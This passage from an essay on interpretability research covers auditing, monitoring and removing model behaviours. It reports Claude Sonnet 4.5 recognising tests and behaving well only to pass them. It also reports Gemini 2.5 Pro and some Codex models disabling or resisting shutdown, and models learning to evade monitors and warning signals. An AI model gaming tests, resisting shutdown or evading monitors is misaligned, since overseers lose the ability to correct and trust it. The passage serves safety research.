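Gao also disputes that ambitious research lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those predicted from its description and check whether the model still performs as well. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest existing tests, so researchers have to start with weaker tests.

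To show progress, Gao compares the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with his team's recent circuits. The older circuit has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. The newer ones explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is harder to make because his team trained new models specifically to have simple circuits, while GPT-2 small was an ordinary model. He guesses that the approach will extend to existing models.

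A reader of his post objected that complete understanding is impossible, because no person can hold in mind all the detail that a large model contains. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. A probable answer is also hard to get, because some parts of the model work against a behaviour and others take over when a researcher removes one. The reader also asked how seeking complete understanding differs from the pragmatic approach if probable answers are acceptable.

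Christopher Potts replies to a similar doubt in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that complete understanding is within reach. Biologists have no complete account of any animal, and much of medicine works without one.

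Another of Gao's readers offers a better defence. If developers find a useful warning signal and train a model until the signal disappears, the model may behave just as badly without triggering it. Choosing among finished models by the signal also favours those that evade it, though more slowly. Developers who understand the cause of the behaviour can try to correct that cause instead. The argument depends on their gaining that understanding in time.

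In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of understanding, a mathematical theory of training that predicts broad quantities, such as how performance depends on the amount of data. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. Such a theory could predict very well without identifying the units behind any particular output.

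### Explanations that people can act on

Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice a mistake. Suppose a medical model tells a doctor that it linked her patient's fatigue with iron deficiency because this is common at the patient's age. If she knows the patient belongs to a group in which another cause is more likely, she can spot the mistake and ask for a correction. An AI agent would then find the responsible features or circuits, compare several edits, apply the one predicted to do the least damage, and check the result.

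This standard is meant to exclude explanations that are merely persuasive. An explanation that makes the doctor trust a wrong answer fails, even if she finds it satisfying. Barez contrasts his approach with systems trained to answer questions about a model's activations, whose answers might be accurate but no help in catching errors. He is willing to give up some generality for explanations that experts can use. So far this is a research plan without results. Barez and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues (2026) among others who want interpretability to meet higher scientific standards and be more useful in practice.

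Acting on an explanation doesn't show that the action was right, as one of Barez's own examples illustrates. A patient who has just taken a long flight has a cough and feels out of breath. The model suggests a lung infection, and the explanation shows that it gave the flight little weight. The proposed correction is to steer the model towards jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which is an emergency. The doctor would see that the model had changed as she wanted, even though later patients might get a more dangerous answer.

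Barez's plan does include checking how each correction affects other cases, but this would help only if the checks included cases like this one and somebody knew the right answers to them.

### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues sort interpretability research into six orientations. The table gives their measures of success and ratings for each one, with the closest of the four goals added for comparison.

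| Orientation | Closest goal | Measure of success | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic: make models safer now | Prediction, control | Results on proxy tasks | High | Medium |
| Ambitious: understand the whole mechanism | Explanation | Faithfulness, and whether people can simulate the model from the explanation | Low | High |
| Developmental: study how abilities form in training | Explanation | Whether measurable changes in training match the formation of mechanisms | Low | Unknown |
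| Across time: forecast and shape training | Prediction, control | Accuracy of forecasts, effects of interventions | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective: train models to explain themselves | Explanation | Agreement between a model's reports and its mechanisms | High | Low |
| Automated: let AI systems do the analysis | Description | Coverage, scalability, robustness, faithfulness | Medium | Low |

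No orientation is rated high for both scalability and robustness to deception. These ratings are judgements, however, and the high rating for ambitious research presumably describes what complete understanding would provide, since nobody completely understands a large model.

The survey also proposes five dimensions for evaluating interpretability claims, including human interpretability. An explanation based only on behaviour can be valuable on this dimension if it helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs. The choice of method therefore depends on what someone needs to do, and looking inside a model is not an advantage in itself.

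### Three practical needs

The next table matches three needs with goals and with the queries that fit them best.

| Need | Goal | Query | Inputs the answer has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a model before release | Prediction | Clamping, applied to units that represent being tested | Situations outside the tests |
| Monitor a model in use | Description, as a basis for prediction | Gnostic neurons | Whatever users send, including attempts to evade the monitor |
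| Remove an unwanted behaviour | Control | Ablation, with a check for side effects | Every input that could bring the behaviour out, and a broad sample of others |

None of these queries is a perfect fit. Ablation, for example, may produce a different output that is no better.

### Auditing before release

An auditor wants to know how a model will behave once people use it, but she can only observe it in tests. If the model recognises the tests, its behaviour there may be misleading.

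Google DeepMind's team describes an example from Anthropic in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better.

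The small network can show what such an experiment might get right or wrong. Let a be 1 when the network is in real use and 0 when it is in a test. Let b be 1 when it has a chance to misbehave, and let an output of 1 mean that it misbehaves. The auditor can set b, but a is always 0 in her tests, so she clamps hidden units to imitate real use.

| Condition | Output when b = 0 | Output when b = 1 |
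|---|---|---|
| Test, no intervention | 0 | 0 |
| Test, h1 clamped at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test, h4 clamped at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, h3 clamped at 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Real use | 0 | 1 |

Clamping h1 reveals exactly what the network does in real use. An auditor who clamped only h4, which also carries a, would find nothing and wrongly pass the network. Clamping h3 at 2 makes the network misbehave even when b is 0, something it never does in real use.

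Similarly, the direction subtracted in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour that it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but thinks auditors should check for it. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. The result is therefore good evidence that the score of 0% was misleading, but the rate in real use may not be 8%.

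Examining the model's internals had a clear advantage here over the obvious behavioural alternative, which is to write more realistic tests. Such tests are difficult to write, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce them.

In other audits, reading a model's activations has not clearly helped. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents investigated other models. Some agents could use activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but the oracles gave them no clear advantage. Google DeepMind's team found that the best way to extract secret knowledge was to force a model's answer to begin with words such as "My secret is" and let it continue, which requires no access to activations.

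Sparse autoencoders may be more useful when auditors don't know what they are looking for. The team credits them with some unexpected discoveries, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Once researchers know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead.

An audit that finds nothing wrong is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds no cause of deception and declares the model safer. The cause might be a feature the team never examined, one with a harmless description. They recommend stating what the audit covered, for example that it found no deception circuit among the top-scoring 10% of components. Showing that no such circuit exists anywhere in the model requires answering a global query, which is much harder.

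### Monitoring in use

A monitor has to judge each conversation quickly, usually without knowing the right answer. It can check whether the model's activations contain a sign of trouble, such as an intention to deceive. Finding units that indicate such trouble is a gnostic neuron query, with troubling examples in X and harmless ones in Y. In practice, researchers often train a probe on many units at once. Google DeepMind's team considers probes effective and light on compute, while Barez and colleagues note that filters that read only the text tend either to be easy to fool or to need a lot of compute.

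A model's internals can reveal a problem before behavioural tests do. Barez and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that features associated with emergent misalignment sometimes did so. Internals seem most useful when researchers already know which internal state matters, as Huang and colleagues' predictions of wrong answers suggested.

Even an accurate monitor can produce too many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. People would need a further test to tell which alarms are correct.

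Coverage is another difficulty. Wiblin, summarising his 2025 interview with Nanda, writes that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", if they also use other techniques. If the model uses all its concepts equally often, a monitor this good would catch about 81% of those uses. But if the concept that matters is among the 10% it can't detect, the monitor may miss it every time. A model trained against the monitor might also learn to represent its plans in ways the monitor can't detect.

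### Removing a behaviour

The simplest way to remove a behaviour may be to find out why it happens and change the instructions. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems, the model received a message that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

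The researchers started by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, as instructed. They then changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model always complied. They had explained and removed the behaviour without examining the model's internals. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

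A prompt also leaves the model's abilities in place. Barez and colleagues point out that models can follow instructions less well in long conversations, and that attackers can get around a prompt or remove it. Permanently ridding a model of dangerous knowledge requires changing its weights, unless developers prevent it from learning the knowledge at all.

The survey describes a method of each kind. PISCES, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder to edit a finished model:

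1. Find the features that correspond to the unwanted concept.
2. Find the columns of a perceptron layer's output weights that activate those features.
3. Make the features' values in those columns negative, and convert the result back into weights.

This reduced accuracy on the target concepts almost to chance and damaged other knowledge less than competing methods did. But Barez and colleagues warn that certain prompts may still retrieve some of the removed knowledge without alerting the developers. Google DeepMind's team also reports generally poor results from using sparse autoencoders to make models forget.

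The other method, by O'Brien and colleagues (2026), doesn't use the model's internals. They removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted learning the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. This is strong evidence that the knowledge was absent and not just hidden, but the method requires training a new model. A model may also find the missing information online. Researchers tested the two methods differently, so these results don't show which removes knowledge more thoroughly.

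Developers can't always clean the data, however, because sometimes every training example contains a misleading cue, such as a hint that the model is in a training environment. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang stopped a model from learning such cues without changing the data by ablating the directions for unwanted concepts during training. The same method can prevent emergent misalignment. Developers who use it need to know which directions to ablate, but not how the rest of the network works.
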